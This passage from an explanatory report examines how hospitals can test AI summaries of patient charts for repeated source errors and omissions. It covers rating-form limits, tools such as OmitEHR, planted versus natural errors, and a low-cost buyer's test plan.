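The form defines an accurate summary as "true and free of incorrect information", but its detailed instructions apply a different standard. Raters are not to count an incorrect statement as a fabrication or falsification if the model repeated it from a clinician's note. The top score requires only that every statement can be traced to the notes, so a summary that repeated the mistaken "PE" entry could get full marks. This is a fair way to assess the model, but a hospital would be misled if it read the score as a measure of whether the summary is true.

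The instructions treat a statement as a problem if it was once correct but no longer is. A rater could lower the score for "The patient is on heparin" if one of the notes recorded that heparin had been stopped, but would have no reason to if every note contained the outdated statement. The simplest fix would be to keep the existing accuracy item and add another that compares important claims with a better reference.

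The form's scores are also more reliable when several people rate each summary. Croxford and colleagues report an overall reliability of 0.867 out of 1, but this figure is for the combined scores of several raters. Agreement between individual raters on the accuracy item was only 0.394, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most summaries received high accuracy scores, which tends to lower such measures. Even so, a hospital with one rater per summary should expect noisy results.

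Other methods test whether a summary is good enough for a later decision. *DistillNote* (Oss Boll et al., 2025) trained models to predict a diagnosis of heart failure from either a patient's full admission note or an AI summary of it. The average AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, was 0.94 with full notes and 0.90 with the shortest summaries, which were about a fifth as long. An AI judge rated the shortest summaries best for factual reliability, yet they gave the worst predictions, so a summary can be faithful and still omit information needed for the next decision.

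DistillNote would probably miss most source errors, because its benchmark is the full note. A false statement that appears in both the note and the summary could mislead the predictions made from each equally, leaving no gap between them. This kind of comparison becomes more useful with paired records. A tester could show doctors the summaries of the clean and altered heparin charts and ask whether the patient needs another way to prevent clots. If they answer correctly for the clean chart and wrongly for the altered one, the error has affected a decision. The experiment would also show whether doctors who see a flag check the orders or ignore it.

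Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, address missing information. Their program works as follows:

1. It learns from thousands of past admissions which sentences in the notes clinicians tended to cover in their own summaries.
2. For a new admission, it ranks every sentence by how likely a clinician would be to include it.
3. A language model checks whether the AI summary covers the top 100.
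4. The program lists those that the summary does not cover as possible omissions.

Two doctors reviewed ten candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one doctor considered 141 of the 250 meaningful, and both agreed on 71. When a language model judged the importance of every sentence instead, the figures were 83 and 17. OmitEHR took less than 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13 per summary.

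These results measure precision but not recall, because nobody read the full charts to count the omissions that the program failed to list. The doctors also saw no decoys, such as facts that the summary already covered, which would have shown how readily they accepted a candidate omission.

OmitEHR could help when a summary keeps a false statement and drops its correction. If a summary included the "PE" but left out the later note that the patient had never had one, the program might list that note as missing. But it doesn't check whether the notes are correct, so it could also list "continue heparin" as missing when it should have been left out. A hospital would have to check the listed sentences against the orders before adding them to the summary.

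### Are planted errors too easy?

Tests need planted errors because nobody has a complete list of the real ones. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a paper on errors in scientific databases, argues that without labels showing which values are wrong, nobody can measure the share that a checker finds. The researchers therefore built an artificial literature with known errors.

A system may catch planted errors more easily than natural ones. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 chip designs. Across 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug usually changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that a person or model wrote to look right.

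*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a larger gap for a system that answers questions from a database. Checks by a model judge held back 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, depending on the kind of error. The full confidence score held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers the system produced on its own. The 70% to 90% range also overstates how well the checks catch planted errors, because the system already held back at least a third of the same answers before the errors were added.

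Neither result comes from medicine, and chart errors vary more in how easy they are to catch. A hysterectomy in a man's history is easier to catch than most errors a tester would invent, while an outdated heparin entry is hard to catch because it is consistent with the rest of the chart. Still, a hospital should assume that its flags will catch a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones.

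Testers can make test documents more realistic by imitating errors that people have found. Fox and colleagues describe errors in notes written by AI scribes that testers could copy. In one consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately switched to a wrist brace, but the note recorded that the thumb splint had been applied. In another, a patient recalled a blood sugar measure of about 7.7%, but the note gave it as exactly 7.0%.

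### When the better reference is wrong too

Drug data can conflict with notes for harmless reasons. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared 27,552 mentions of drugs in outpatient notes with the patients' structured medication histories. Only 16.7% had an exact match from the same visit. The share rose to 90.2% when a match could also be the same ingredient or the same broad type of drug, within 30 days of the note.

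A tester who requires exact matches between the summary and the record could count most drug mentions as errors. But with a looser rule, the tester could miss errors, for example by accepting a record of warfarin as support for a claim about heparin. Jiang and colleagues advise against using structured history as the only reference. A hospital's log of doses given should be better evidence of what an inpatient received.

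Expert review is slow. In the PDSQI-9 study, a senior doctor took about ten minutes to rate a summary of notes that typically ran to about 3,000 words. Croxford and colleagues cite a finding that one patient in five arrives at hospital with a chart about as long as *Moby Dick* (206,000 words). At the same pace, rating a summary of one such chart would take more than 11 hours.

Some errors cannot be detected from the files, such as an aunt's breast cancer recorded as the mother's, so a test should not penalise a model for repeating one. Testers can still plant such errors as a control. If a tool flags them more often than the true entries they replaced, the tester has probably left a clue, such as odd wording.

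### What can a buyer do with modest means?

A hospital does not need a research programme to learn something useful about a tool it may buy. It could begin with one dangerous kind of error, such as a stale entry for a blood thinner:

1. Take 40 recent charts in which such a drug was stopped, choosing consecutive cases so that easy ones don't dominate.
2. Copy them to a test system, because a planted error must never enter a live chart.
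3. Have a pharmacist make a clean and an altered version of each, and have a second person check them.
4. Fix the version of the tool and run it three times on every record.
5. Count silent repeats, flagged repeats, omissions and flags on clean records.

This produces 240 summaries. If the pharmacist needs half an hour to prepare each pair and a minute to find the relevant line in each summary, the work takes about 24 hours. The result will be rough, because even if the tool never silently repeated the error in the 40 altered charts, its true rate of doing so could be as high as about 7%. But a tool that repeated it in 25 of them would clearly need better access to the drug orders, or a warning that it hasn't read them.

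The hospital should also check some unaltered records, because planted errors can't show how common real ones are. It could run the tool in the background before any doctor sees the output, and compare the current drugs in 50 summaries with the log of doses. If those summaries contained 200 claims about current drugs and 10 were false, the error rate would be 5%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 9%. The tester should note which of the 10 false claims were already in the notes, since only those count towards e. A nurse could also read a few patients their listed allergies and past operations and ask whether they are right.

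Other buyers may find this easier. A shop that wants an assistant to summarise its refund rules knows which policy is in force, so it already has a better reference. It can supply the current policy alone, then the current and old ones together, then the old one alone, and count how often the assistant gives the old refund period. Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar test with medical and legal advice.

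The hospital can reuse the same set of records whenever it changes which documents the tool can read or the supplier changes the model. When a doctor or patient finds a real error in a chart, staff can add a protected copy of the uncorrected chart to the set. Over time this would give the hospital natural errors to test alongside the planted ones, although only of the kinds that somebody noticed.
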